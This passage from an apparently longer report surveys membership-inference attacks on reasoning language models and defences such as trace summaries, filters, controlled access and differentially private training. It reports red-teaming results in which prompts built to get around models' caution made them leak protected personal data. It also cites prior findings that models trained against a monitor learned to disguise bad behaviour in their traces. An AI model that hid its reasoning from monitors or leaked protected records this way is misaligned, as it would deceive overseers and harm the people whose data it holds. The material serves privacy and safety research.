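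Zhang and colleagues grouped the attempts at each problem by shared steps, and most practised problems had two to four groups. About 45% of practised problems had at most two groups, compared with 22% of unpractised ones.

### Scoring the nearest neighbours

Zhang and colleagues designed a score called Min-kNN Distance to detect these groups. The attacker samples 32 attempts at a problem and computes the edit distance between every pair. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. For each attempt, the attacker keeps only the distance to its nearest neighbour, d. The score is the average of the 10 smallest:

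Min-kNN = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10

A low score suggests that the model practised the problem.

A toy example with four attempts shows why the score uses nearest neighbours. The problem is to find the price of five pens when three cost £6, and the attempts are:

- one pen costs 2 so five cost 10
- one pen costs 2 so 5 cost 10
- multiply 6 by 5 thirds to get 10
- multiply 6 by 5 thirds which is 10

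Each attempt has eight words. The first two differ by one word, so their distance is 1/8, or 0.125. The last two differ by two words, so their distance is 0.25. Any attempt from the first pair differs from any in the second by seven words, a distance of 0.875. The nearest-neighbour distances are therefore 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average of the three smallest is 0.17.

Suppose an unpractised problem gives nearest-neighbour distances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. Its score is 0.54, so the two problems are easy to tell apart. A plain average over all six pairs would hide much of this difference. That average is 0.65 for the practised problem, because four of the six pairs compare attempts that take different routes.

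### How well the score works

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on eight models. Four were public reasoning models, and they trained the other four themselves on logic puzzles. The table compares the AUC of Min-kNN with that of perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts a text:

| Model | Source of non-members | Min-kNN | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Other problem collections | 0.72 | 0.63 |
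| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | Other problem collections | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Other problem collections | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SimpleRL-32B | Other problem collections | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, first puzzle type | Same type of puzzle | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first puzzle type | Same type of puzzle | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, second puzzle type | Same type of puzzle | 0.68 | 0.44 |
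| Qwen2.5-7B, second puzzle type | Same type of puzzle | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Min-kNN scored 0.70 on average and did better than the six other tests in the comparison, most of which need the model's word probabilities.

The results for the public models are less convincing because perplexity, which should reveal little about this kind of training, averages 0.67 on those four models and only 0.53 on the other four. The members and non-members probably differed in some other way, such as age, difficulty or how often they appeared in the pre-training data. The non-members came mostly from hard competitions, and a model may write more varied attempts at a hard problem whether or not it was trained on that problem.

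*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large this distribution shift can be. It compares 30 olympiad-level problems used in a model's reinforcement learning (members) with 30 problems from a 2026 competition (non-members). Before the reinforcement learning, the base model could solve 8 of the members but only 1 of the non-members, given five attempts at each.

Their own test measures how removing key information from a problem changes the model's internal activations. An outsider can't run it on a commercial model, but it had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.82 on logic puzzles where the members and non-members came from the same source, so reinforcement learning does leave a trace that distribution shift can't explain.

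The puzzle models also provide the better evidence for Min-kNN, which averages 0.68 on them. Each member puzzle appeared three times in the training data. Each test used only 100 puzzles, so the lowest result, 0.57, could easily be due to chance.

An attacker doesn't need the exact wording of a problem. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the training problems for DAPO-Qwen-32B, the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. A developer who paraphrases benchmark questions before training on them may therefore still be detected. The result doesn't answer the objection about distribution shift, because a reworded problem is as hard as the original.

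### Randomness that helps the attacker

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so its answers to the same question vary. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Min-kNN worked better at higher temperatures and, up to a point, with more attempts, even though one might expect the randomness to protect the training data as noise protects a count.

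An attacker on TableBuilder tries to average away the noise that hides a fixed number, whereas Min-kNN measures the variation among attempts at a problem. More attempts make it easier to find the groups of similar solutions. At a low temperature, attempts at any problem look much alike, which hides the difference between practised and unpractised problems. The first attack on Diffix also relied on variation, because the spread of the differences was more informative than their average.

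A provider could copy TableBuilder's repeatable noise by returning a stored answer whenever someone repeats a question. An attacker might then reword the problem 32 times, just as a database user can describe the same people in different words. Zhang and colleagues tested one rewording at a time, so their results don't show whether answers to 32 different wordings would still reveal the groups.

The attack takes little compute. Generating and comparing 32 attempts took about 6.7 seconds per problem on one of the models. The attempts were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the attack needs only the opening of a long reasoning trace.

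### Detecting the data behind a distilled model

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning traces. A company may want to know whether someone distilled its model, and a researcher may want to know whether the prompts used for distillation included benchmark questions. Because the small model trains on fixed texts, its word probabilities are better evidence of what was in its training data than they would be after reinforcement learning.

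Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, use the token probabilities in a single answer to test whether a question was in a distilled model's training set. They found that the model produces more near-certain tokens when it answers a question from that set. Their score measures how far the probability of each of the first 300 tokens falls below a high threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.7 falls short by 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.99 has no shortfall. A low average shortfall suggests that the question was in the training set.

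The attacker needs only the question, not the trace the model trained on. In the main experiment, the test had an AUC of 0.92 and identified 47% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Members and non-members came from the same dataset, so distribution shift is unlikely to explain the result. If a tenth of the candidate questions were members, about 84% of the flagged questions would be members. That is much better than BlackSpectrum's result for book passages, though a service can block this version of the test by withholding the probabilities.

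Tests that use only text are weaker or need more outside knowledge. Min-kNN had an AUC of 0.76 on the distilled model OpenR1-Distill-7B, compared with 0.70 for perplexity, but the non-members again came from other collections.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for an attacker who already has a candidate trace. The attacker gives the model the beginning of the trace, samples 16 continuations and measures how much they overlap with the rest of it. The AUC was 0.90 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.81 for one distilled from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The non-members were the other teacher model's traces for the same questions, so the test may mainly detect whose style the small model learned. Such evidence would help DeepSeek show that someone had copied its model, but it wouldn't show which traces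 they used.

Yin and colleagues raised the AUCs to roughly 0.98 and 0.86 by further training the distilled model with rewards for reproducing the candidate text. This training requires the model's weights, so it works only on open-weight models.

### Subtracting an old version from a new one

The attacks described so far use a single version of a model. Developers often release several versions, and an outsider who can query two of them can compare them. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) showed in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* that such a comparison can reveal whole phrases from the data added in an update.

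For each word in a phrase, the attacker asks both versions how probable that word is after the words before it. Let pᵢ be the old version's probability for word i, and pᵢ′ the new version's. The differential score adds up the changes:

score = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)

Suppose the old version gives the three words of a phrase probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, and the new version gives them 0.03, 0.22 and 0.60. The score is the sum of the changes, 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.72. A relative score divides each change by the old probability before adding, which gives 2 + 10 + 5 = 17. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the relative score is less affected by random differences between the versions, which can arise even when both are trained on the same data, because training starts from random weights.

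An attacker can search for leaked phrases without having one in mind, using a program that starts with single words, adds one word at a time and keeps the phrases with the highest scores. In one experiment, the old model was trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, and the new model on the same comments plus 25,000 tokens from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Given the word "Turkey", the search returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the new model did not find it among the first 10,000 results.

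This attack comes closest to a tracker's subtraction because the two training sets overlap almost completely. Whatever both versions learned from the Reddit comments largely cancels out, though not exactly, since a model's probabilities aren't sums of contributions from individual records. The attack also needs those probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the attack was less effective when only some of the model's predictions were returned. Mixing extra harmless text into the update did not reliably protect the sensitive part.

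Someone who can query only one version can make a related comparison. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict words in a document twice, once with extracts from similar documents in the prompt and once without. Each word scores +1 if the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if they do the opposite, and 0 otherwise. Extracts tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text and worsen them on text the model has memorised. They corrected 2 words and spoiled 11 in one patent from the training data, but corrected 10 and spoiled 1 in a newer patent.

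The method needs only the predicted words and at most 3,200 requests for a collection of 100 documents. It separated whole collections with an average AUC of 0.95, but single documents with an AUC of only about 0.74. The unseen collections were all newer than the training data, so these figures may partly reflect distribution shift. A publisher could use the method to investigate a large archive, but it is much less useful to someone checking for one patient's letter.

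### When deletion exposes the deleted record

In many countries, people can ask a company to delete their personal data. The company may then have to remove the data's influence from its models, which is called machine unlearning. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without the person's record. But an attacker who can query the model before and after the deletion has access to two versions whose training data differ only by that record.

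*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on classifiers. Suppose the addiction clinic's model predicts how patients will respond to treatment, and Neil asks the clinic to delete his record. Alice enters Neil's details into the old and new versions of the model and gets two sets of probabilities. To interpret the results, she trains similar models on her own data, deletes records from them and trains another program to recognize the effect of a deletion.

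In the experiment with a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, an attack on the original model alone had an AUC of about 0.5. Comparing the two versions raised it to 0.89. The original model's outputs for members and non-members were so similar that they revealed almost nothing about membership, so it was Neil's request for more privacy that would have exposed him. The attack also worked when the developer deleted several records at once or added new ones in the same update.

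Chen and colleagues' attack failed when the model reported only its most probable label, but it still worked when the model also reported that label's probability. Like the attack on model updates, it therefore depends on small numerical changes that a coarser answer can hide.

Deletion can also expose people whose records stay in the model. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes a method that compares the model's versions before and after deletion to test whether a record remained. This probably works because each remaining record influenced both versions, so the attacker has two outputs to learn from instead of one. Privacy budgets add up across releases for the same reason. The paper's experiments covered only image classifiers.

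An attacker needs the old version, but withdrawing it may not stop the attack. People who downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. With a commercial service, an attacker must have questioned the old version about the right record before the deletion and saved the answers, which is a real obstacle for someone who only later becomes curious about Neil.

### Comparing reasoning across versions

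Liu and colleagues compared reasoning traces from successive versions of a model, although they studied reinforcement learning, not deletion. They trained two Qwen models with two algorithms each, producing four trained models. They drew both members and non-members from the test portion of a standard collection of maths problems. For each problem, they sampled eight answers from the model before training and eight after.

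They then measured how often each version was right and how much the two versions' word probabilities differed on the new answers. A program trained on labelled examples combined these measurements into a score. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the four models, compared with at most 0.65 for the older tests. At a 0.1% false-positive rate it caught 7% to 15% of members. These rates are uncertain because the test used only about 500 problems.

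The results depended on whether the model could still learn from a problem. If its attempts are all right or all wrong, the formula for the weights favors none of them, and training has little to reinforce. The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55 for problems that both versions always solved, between 0.53 and 0.69 for problems that neither ever solved, and between 0.77 and 0.94 for the rest.

Much of this evidence is visible in the text. The new version's success rate, which anyone with an answer key can calculate, was the most useful single measurement for ranking problems. On its own, however, it identified almost no members at the 0.1% false-positive rate, because the new version also did well on easy problems it had never practised. The word probabilities were more precise evidence, but attempts to estimate them from text had mixed results. When another model reworded the answers without changing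 the final result, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.67.

Unlike studying a single version, comparing versions lets the attacker subtract any difference in difficulty between members and non-members that existed before training. In *From Representation to Readout*, the model solved 14.1% of attempts at the member problems and 13.2% at the non-members before reinforcement learning, and 17.0% and 8.8% afterwards. The gap therefore grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, and the initial difference in difficulty can account for very little of it. Even with 32 attempts at each of 128 problems, the uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9 points. The result is evidence about the 64 practised problems as a group, but only weak evidence about any one of them.

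The same method could in principle test whether a deletion changes how a model reasons about a passage, but the signal would probably be much weaker. In a full run, Liu and colleagues' models practised each problem about 60 times, whereas a patient's letter might appear only once in the training data. Successive commercial models also differ by far more than one record, so a change in their reasoning about the letter could have many other causes.

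## Hiding, summarising and filtering reasoning traces

Much like a statistical office, a company that runs a reasoning model can publish a less detailed version of a trace, cut out the sensitive parts, or withhold the trace entirely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold raw traces from ordinary users, but mainly to prevent copying and misuse. Any protection this gives against membership tests is a side effect, and there is little evidence for it.

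### What users can see in late 2026

OpenAI returns a summary of the reasoning only to customers who request one, and may ask them to verify their organisation first. Anthropic's newest models leave summaries off by default. The company is also testing a setting that hides the reasoning but returns progress updates, usually a sentence or two each, while Claude works through a long task. According to *Gemini가 생각 중*, the Korean edition of Google's guide for programmers, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 return an encrypted record of the reasoning and an optional summary, which can be empty if the model did little reasoning.

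DeepSeek still returns the chain of thought, as do open-weight models that people run themselves. *Reasoning Parser*, a guide to the model-serving software LightLLM, describes how DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 write their reasoning as ordinary text between two markers. A developer notes in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, also gives full access to its reasoning.

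OpenAI restricts how customers can reuse stored reasoning and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic says it shows summaries because they keep the benefits of thinking while "preventing misuse". It offers to omit them mainly so that the answer starts to appear sooner. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, attribute the secrecy of all three companies to a wish to protect intellectual property and limit information leaks. In its documentation for an earlier model, DeepSeek instead invited users to "view, display, and distill" the model's reasoning.

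None of these reasons concerns whether a passage was in the training data, so the companies probably didn't design their summaries to hide it.

### What a summary removes

Summarising a trace removes detail, as merging the rows of a table does, so the summary should reveal less than the full trace about how the model reacted to a passage.

*When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, the paper that introduced BlackSpectrum, includes a small test of this idea. It used 100 passages from books that the developers believed Claude Sonnet 4 had trained on and 100 from books published after May 2025. GPT-3.5 shortened each of Claude's traces, and the developers then scored the shortened versions in the usual way:

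| Measure | Original traces | Shortened traces |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.746 | 0.685 |
| AUC | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 33% | 5% |

The developers tried summaries five or six sentences long and summaries two or three sentences long, but published scores for only one length. The prompt they printed asks for five or six sentences, so the scores are probably for the longer summaries.

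The last row looks like complete protection, because catching 5% of members at a 5% false-positive rate is no better than guessing. If a tenth of the candidate passages were members, about 42% of the passages flagged using the original traces would be members, compared with 10% of those flagged using the shortened ones.

The other two rows tell a different story. Accuracy here is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the test classifies correctly. At 0.685, the test still flags members 37 percentage points more often than non-members, down from 49 points with the original traces. An attacker who can tolerate more false alarms therefore loses only part of the signal. (The accuracy and AUC columns may be swapped, as they almost certainly are in the same paper's comparison of traces with answers. That would make the fall in AUC larger, from 0.746 to 0.685, but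 still leave it well above 0.5.)

The 5% figure is also unreliable. With 100 non-members, the threshold depends on the five or so that score highest, so a few odd summaries can move it a lot. The published p-values imply that the gap between the average scores of members and non-members shrank from about 0.90 standard deviations to 0.63. If the scores followed bell curves with a gap of 0.63, the test would catch about 15% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, rather than 5%.

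An attacker who has a whole book can also combine scores from several passages. If the errors on different passages were independent, averaging ten scores would widen a gap of 0.63 standard deviations to about 2, which would identify about 64% of member books at the same false-positive rate. Errors on passages from the same book tend to occur together, so the real gain would be smaller, but summaries may still protect a single letter better than they protect a novel.

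### Some of the traces were already summaries

At least two of the four models in the main BlackSpectrum experiment returned summaries written by the provider. The paper acknowledges this for GPT-5 mini. Sample code in an earlier version of Google's *Gemini thinking*, from mid-2025, shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash also returned summaries, because it prints the model's thoughts under the label "Thoughts Summary".

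It is less clear whether Claude Sonnet 4's traces were complete. The Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 as returning its full thinking and Claude 4 as returning a summary. The June 2025 version of Anthropic's *extended thinking* adds that the first few lines were more detailed than the rest. But when Anthropic launched Claude 4, it said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising. Reasoning about a short passage is rarely long, so most of the Claude traces were probably complete. The published example reads like raw reasoning, with Claude commenting in the first person on how familiar the passage seems.

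The fourth model, QwQ-32B, has open weights and shows its raw reasoning. For book passages, its AUC was slightly lower than for Gemini's summaries and slightly higher than for GPT-5 mini's. For arXiv passages, it was slightly higher than for Gemini's and much higher than for GPT-5 mini's. These comparisons are rough because the models differ in training data and many other ways. Still, at least Gemini's summaries, which customers were already seeing, preserved most of whatever BlackSpectrum detects.

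That may not be evidence of training, because the members were all older than the non-members. A summary can easily preserve a remark that a passage looks recent.

In the *Nineteen Eighty-Four* example, GPT-3.5's summary drops Claude's statements that it recognises the passage and is quite confident, but keeps the link to Orwell, the scene's place in the story, and Claude's admission of uncertainty. A summary is meant to keep the main ideas, and whether the model identified the passage is one of them.

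A summariser follows no fixed rule, so it can describe one trace as "the model recognises the passage" and another as "the model considers several sources". A provider could get closer to real coarsening by choosing from a short list of standard messages, such as "checking the question" or "comparing possible answers", none of which mention familiarity, but users would learn very little from them.

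### Filters for personal data

Filtering resembles cell suppression because the provider publishes most of a trace and removes the risky parts. Researchers have tested filtering mainly on personal data copied from the prompt.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, put invented personal details into prompts and told six models not to repeat them. The details covered 11 types, from names and job titles to credit card numbers. They then asked each model for the details, either directly or with an instruction to reason step by step and list the steps. Details leaked in 52.3% of the direct tests and 86.3% of the step-by-step ones. Llama 3.3 revealed email addresses in 1% of direct tests and 100% of step-by-step tests.

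The step-by-step prompt was designed to get around the models' caution, so the increase reflects more than the effect of ordinary reasoning. It still suggests that a model can apply a confidentiality rule to its answer but fail to apply it in its reasoning.

Ahrend and colleagues then compared four filters:

- a set of patterns, such as "@" for an email address
- a simple classifier trained on 2,220 examples
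- a program that recognises names and other entities
- a second language model acting as a judge

The filters' scores weighted a leaked credit card number nine times as heavily as a leaked name. No filter was best for every model and length of reasoning. Early versions of the judge tended to write long replies that could repeat the data it was supposed to catch.

These filters look for strings of text, so they miss facts that a model reveals in different words. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) gave models the invented records of three people and a rule against telling the logged-in user about the other two. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, almost never disclosed a protected record directly. But when asked whether another person was born before the user, it answered correctly 96% of the time. A filter for dates of birth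 wouldn't detect a one-word reply to that question.

A membership test depends even less on personal details. A trace that describes a passage as very familiar and names the novel doesn't contain anyone's address or diagnosis, so all four filters could leave it intact. Ahrend and colleagues exclude training data from their study, and their results don't show whether any of the filters would weaken BlackSpectrum.

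Developers can also train a model to keep private details out of its traces. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, cite earlier tests in which models broke privacy instructions in their reasoning 19% to 78% of the time. They trained six small models on up to 3,000 examples of following instructions about how to reason, such as using bullet points or imitating Albert Einstein. None of the examples concerned privacy. The trained models scored about 22 percentage points higher on average on two privacy tests, and the largest gain was 52 points, though some models became less useful at the task itself.

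### When a redaction gives something away

Filtering reasoning traces for membership leaks would mean removing signs that a model recognises a passage. There appears to be no published experiment on this, so the rest of this argument is inferred from how suppression fails elsewhere.

Anthropic marks some of Claude's reasoning as redacted for safety. AWS's *Thinking encryption* advises companies that use Claude 3.7 to consider telling their users why part of the reasoning is unreadable. Users can therefore see that a redaction has happened, although these redactions are unrelated to membership.

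Suppose a provider added a second filter that blanked any reasoning in which the model recognised a text. If the filter blanked 30% of traces about members and 2% of traces about non-members, a blank would raise an attacker's estimate that the text was a member from 10% to about 63%. The filter would turn a vague difference in tone into a yes-or-no signal. Removing the reasoning without leaving a marker might not help, because the trace would be unusually short or would skip a step.

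The closest evidence is from Otroshi Shahreza's tests of prompt data. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. In its reasoning, the model checked the diagnosis before refusing. If half of the people have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that the person in question has one from 50% to 75%, much as a refusal from a badly designed query auditor can expose a salary.

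The remedy for auditors was to decide whether to refuse a query without looking at the true answer. A provider could likewise hide the reasoning for every request that asks where a passage comes from, whether or not the model recognises it. Anthropic may refuse requests that try to extract Claude's reasoning into the answer. As long as such a rule depends only on the request, a refusal reveals nothing about the training data. But the rule also blocks people with harmless questions, such as a student trying to identify a quotation.

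### Hiding the trace completely

Withholding every trace leaves no revealing gaps, and it would have stopped most of what BlackSpectrum detected in Claude, because Claude's one-word answers revealed little. But an attacker can ask for longer answers, and a user can still ask whether a passage seems familiar.

Hiding traces has a clearer benefit when the data is in the prompt. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, revealed protected records in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. A hospital that puts patients' records into an assistant's instructions therefore has good reason to hide the assistant's traces from patients.

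Hiding is not always effective, however, as Panfilov and colleagues have recovered hidden traces from the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Customers can also learn how long a hidden trace is, because they are billed for it. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning as output, so a customer can estimate its length by subtracting the visible answer's tokens from the billed total, much as a reader can recover a blanked table cell from the table's total.

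If a model reasons for longer about unfamiliar passages, the reported number of reasoning tokens could help a membership test. The signal is probably weak, because in the BlackSpectrum experiment the number of hesitant words, which should rise with the length of the reasoning, worked little better than guessing. Rounding the reported count to the nearest thousand tokens would remove much of the detail with little inconvenience to customers.

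Providers have also restricted temperature, another setting that can help attackers. Min-kNN, the test that compares many attempts at the same problem, works better at a high temperature. Anthropic's newest models reject any temperature other than the default, and DeepSeek's thinking mode ignores the setting. An attacker can still collect many answers, but they will vary less.

### Who loses when traces disappear

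When providers hide reasoning traces, customers pay for reasoning they can't read. A programmer who gets a wrong answer from an assistant can't tell whether it misread the question or made a mistake halfway through. A summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

Outside auditors also lose evidence. A researcher who suspects that benchmark questions leaked into training can no longer compare 32 raw attempts at each question, and a company checking whether a competitor copied its model has less text to examine.

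The effect on safety monitoring depends on the stage at which the provider applies the protection. A provider that hides traces from users can still read the originals, so its staff can look for signs of deception or plans to cheat on a task. Outsiders have to rely on the provider's account of what it found.

Training a model to write cleaner traces can also weaken the provider's monitoring. Puerto and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained against a monitor learned to disguise bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Their own method doesn't use a monitor, and they argue that following a user's instructions is a different case. Training a model never to mention that it recognises a text would be closer to training against a monitor, because the model might keep using what it remembers without showing this in its trace.

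Membership privacy alone is a weak reason to hide reasoning traces. The harm depends on a signal that may partly reflect the age of the passages, while hiding traces would certainly make users and auditors worse off. Leaks of prompt data are a much stronger reason, especially when an organisation includes other people's records in the prompt.

### Controlled access

Besides publishing detailed records or withholding them, statistical offices can let approved researchers use them in a secure facility. A researcher applies with a specific project, completes training and works on the office's computers, either in a locked room or through a remote connection that doesn't allow downloads. Before any result can leave the system and be made public, a trained checker looks for small counts, totals dominated by one firm, and figures that someone could subtract from earlier releases.

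Trained models are difficult to check in this way because a checker can't read several million weights as they would a table of 40 cells. SACRO-ML, an open-source toolkit from a UK research project, runs simulated membership and attribute attacks on a model before it leaves the facility, and the checkers use the results to decide whether to release it. The toolkit also includes versions of common training programs that warn researchers about risky settings, such as those that let a decision tree sort patients into groups of one or two.

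Passing these tests shows only that the attacks in the toolkit failed. Noise with no mathematical proof behind it has the same limitation. The approach is also harder to apply to large language models, because the strongest membership attack described earlier required 128 extra copies of each model. That is practical for a small classifier but not for a commercial chatbot.

A provider could apply controlled access to its traces, withholding them from the public but letting vetted auditors read them in full. Auditors could look for deceptive reasoning, check whether summaries are faithful, and publish findings that quote no private text. OpenAI's verification of organisations that want summaries is a very mild version of this, since it checks customers' identities but not how they use the text.

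The auditors would hardly need traces to answer questions about membership. Inside the provider's facility, they could search the training data for the novelist's book and get a far more reliable answer than any test of the model's tone. They could also find the well-matched non-members that outsiders lack, and use them to measure how much membership information traces leak.

The auditors would still have to check their outputs, because a yes or no about one document is a membership disclosure. A novelist should be able to ask about her own book and a patient about his own letter, but Alice shouldn't be able to ask about Neil's letter. The auditors would also have to check counts of how many listed letters are in the training data, because two lists that differ only by Neil's letter would allow a differencing attack. They would need to keep a log of past releases, as a statistical office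 does.

The arrangement also needs more independence than a statistical office's research room. An office rarely has much to lose from what a researcher finds in its records, but a provider that chose its own auditors and vetted their findings could block evidence that it had trained on pirated books. An outside body should therefore appoint the auditors and decide what they may publish.

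## Language models trained with differential privacy

Summaries and filters change what an outsider can read in a reasoning trace, but they don't provide a proven limit on what the remaining text reveals. Differential privacy could provide one, as it did for the 2020 census, if the developer adds noise to the training process, to the choice of each word as the model writes, or to the finished trace.

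### Noise during training

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. DP-SGD caps each example's share of that change and then blurs the total. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, describe each update in four steps:

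1. The program picks a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of a place in it.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit, C, to length C.
3. It adds up these gradients, then adds noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σC.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and adjusts the weights.

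Suppose a model has two weights, C is 1, and one patient's letter has the gradient (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Removing the letter from the batch then changes the total by a vector of length at most 1, however unusual the letter is, and the noise hides changes of that size.

Each update uses some of the privacy budget, and accounting software calculates the total from the sampling chance, σ and the number of updates. C doesn't affect the budget because the noise grows in proportion to it. Gaussian noise gives a slightly looser guarantee than the Laplace noise used for counts. This guarantee adds a very small probability, δ, to the limit to cover rare outputs for which the e^ε factor fails.

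The differential privacy guarantee applies to the trained weights. The model generates a trace from those weights, a prompt and fresh random numbers, without using the training data again, so the guarantee also covers the trace. It holds however many traces an attacker collects, even if the provider shows every trace in full or the attacker downloads the weights.

The guarantee doesn't cover anything in the prompt, so a trace can still repeat a letter that a doctor pasted in. It also applies to only one training run. If a company trains two versions on the same records at ε = 2 each, the combined guarantee against an attacker who compares them weakens to ε = 4.

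### The limit on membership tests

The guarantee limits membership tests on a model just as it limited Alice's test on the addiction clinic, except that δ is added:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This table gives the limits when δ is negligible. The last column shows the largest possible share of correct flags if a tenth of the candidates are members:

| ε | Most members caught at 5% false positives | Most caught at 0.1% | Most flags that can be right |
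|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 1 | 14% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 4 | no useful limit | 5% | 86% |
| 8 | no useful limit | no useful limit | 99.7% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the limit stops being useful once ε passes 3. When ε is below about 5.1, no test can reach the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues ask for.

BlackSpectrum identified 25% of the book passages that were in the training data, with a 5% false positive rate. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 would rule out this result, but training at ε = 2 would not. These limits hold even for an attacker who knows every other training record, and an outsider reading traces would normally do much worse.

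The limit also applies to comparisons of the same text in and out of the training data. A test that compares old books with new ones could exceed it on a privately trained model without breaking the guarantee, because the test can separate the books by age without the model leaking anything. Researchers could check BlackSpectrum by running it on such a model, where any score above the limit would have to come from the choice of passages.

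### What counts as one record

Text has no natural unit like a census's one record per person, so the developer has to choose what the privacy guarantee protects. Google's VaultGemma, a language model from September 2025, protects sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google's software packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it sampled each document fewer than three times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

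If a text fills k units, its privacy budget is k times as large. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence, so a letter that appears once, within one sequence, has ε = 2. If the letter straddles the boundary between two sequences, ε is 4. If it appears in seven sequences, ε is 14, which allows the letter to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.2 million (e^14), so the guarantee offers no meaningful protection. A novel of 100,000 words fills about 130 sequences. A membership test on the novel might still fail, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will.

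Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can usually provide a fact found in many sequences. The first claim is somewhat stronger than the guarantee, which lets one sequence multiply the probability of a response by up to 7.4.

They also say that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom. Developers rarely know this for web text. Neil's diagnosis might appear in his own forum posts, his doctor's letter and his sister's blog, and a guarantee for each author would still protect these separately, as three people's data.

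### What VaultGemma can and can't do

VaultGemma has about a billion weights and a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token collection as its ordinary Gemma 2 models, in 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips.

Each VaultGemma update used about 518,000 sequences, because a large batch dilutes the noise. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most C. With σ at 0.614, the noise across a billion weights has a length of about 0.614C × √10⁹ / 518,000, or 0.04C. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would have a length of about 19C and would overwhelm the gradient signal. Real gradients partly cancel, so even with VaultGemma's large batch the useful signal is much shorter than C.

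To test for memorisation, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the differentially private model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near copies, in which up to 10% of the text could differ. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorised some text. The private model's result is good evidence against copying but weaker evidence against membership leaks, since Hayes and colleagues could detect training pages that would take hundreds of thousands of attempts to extract.

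The protection made the model much less capable. This table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of an ordinary Google model of similar size and of the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
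| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna report that VaultGemma performs comparably to models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Its performance suffers most on general knowledge. This fits how differential privacy works, since it limits what a model can learn from any single training example, and many facts appear in only a few documents.

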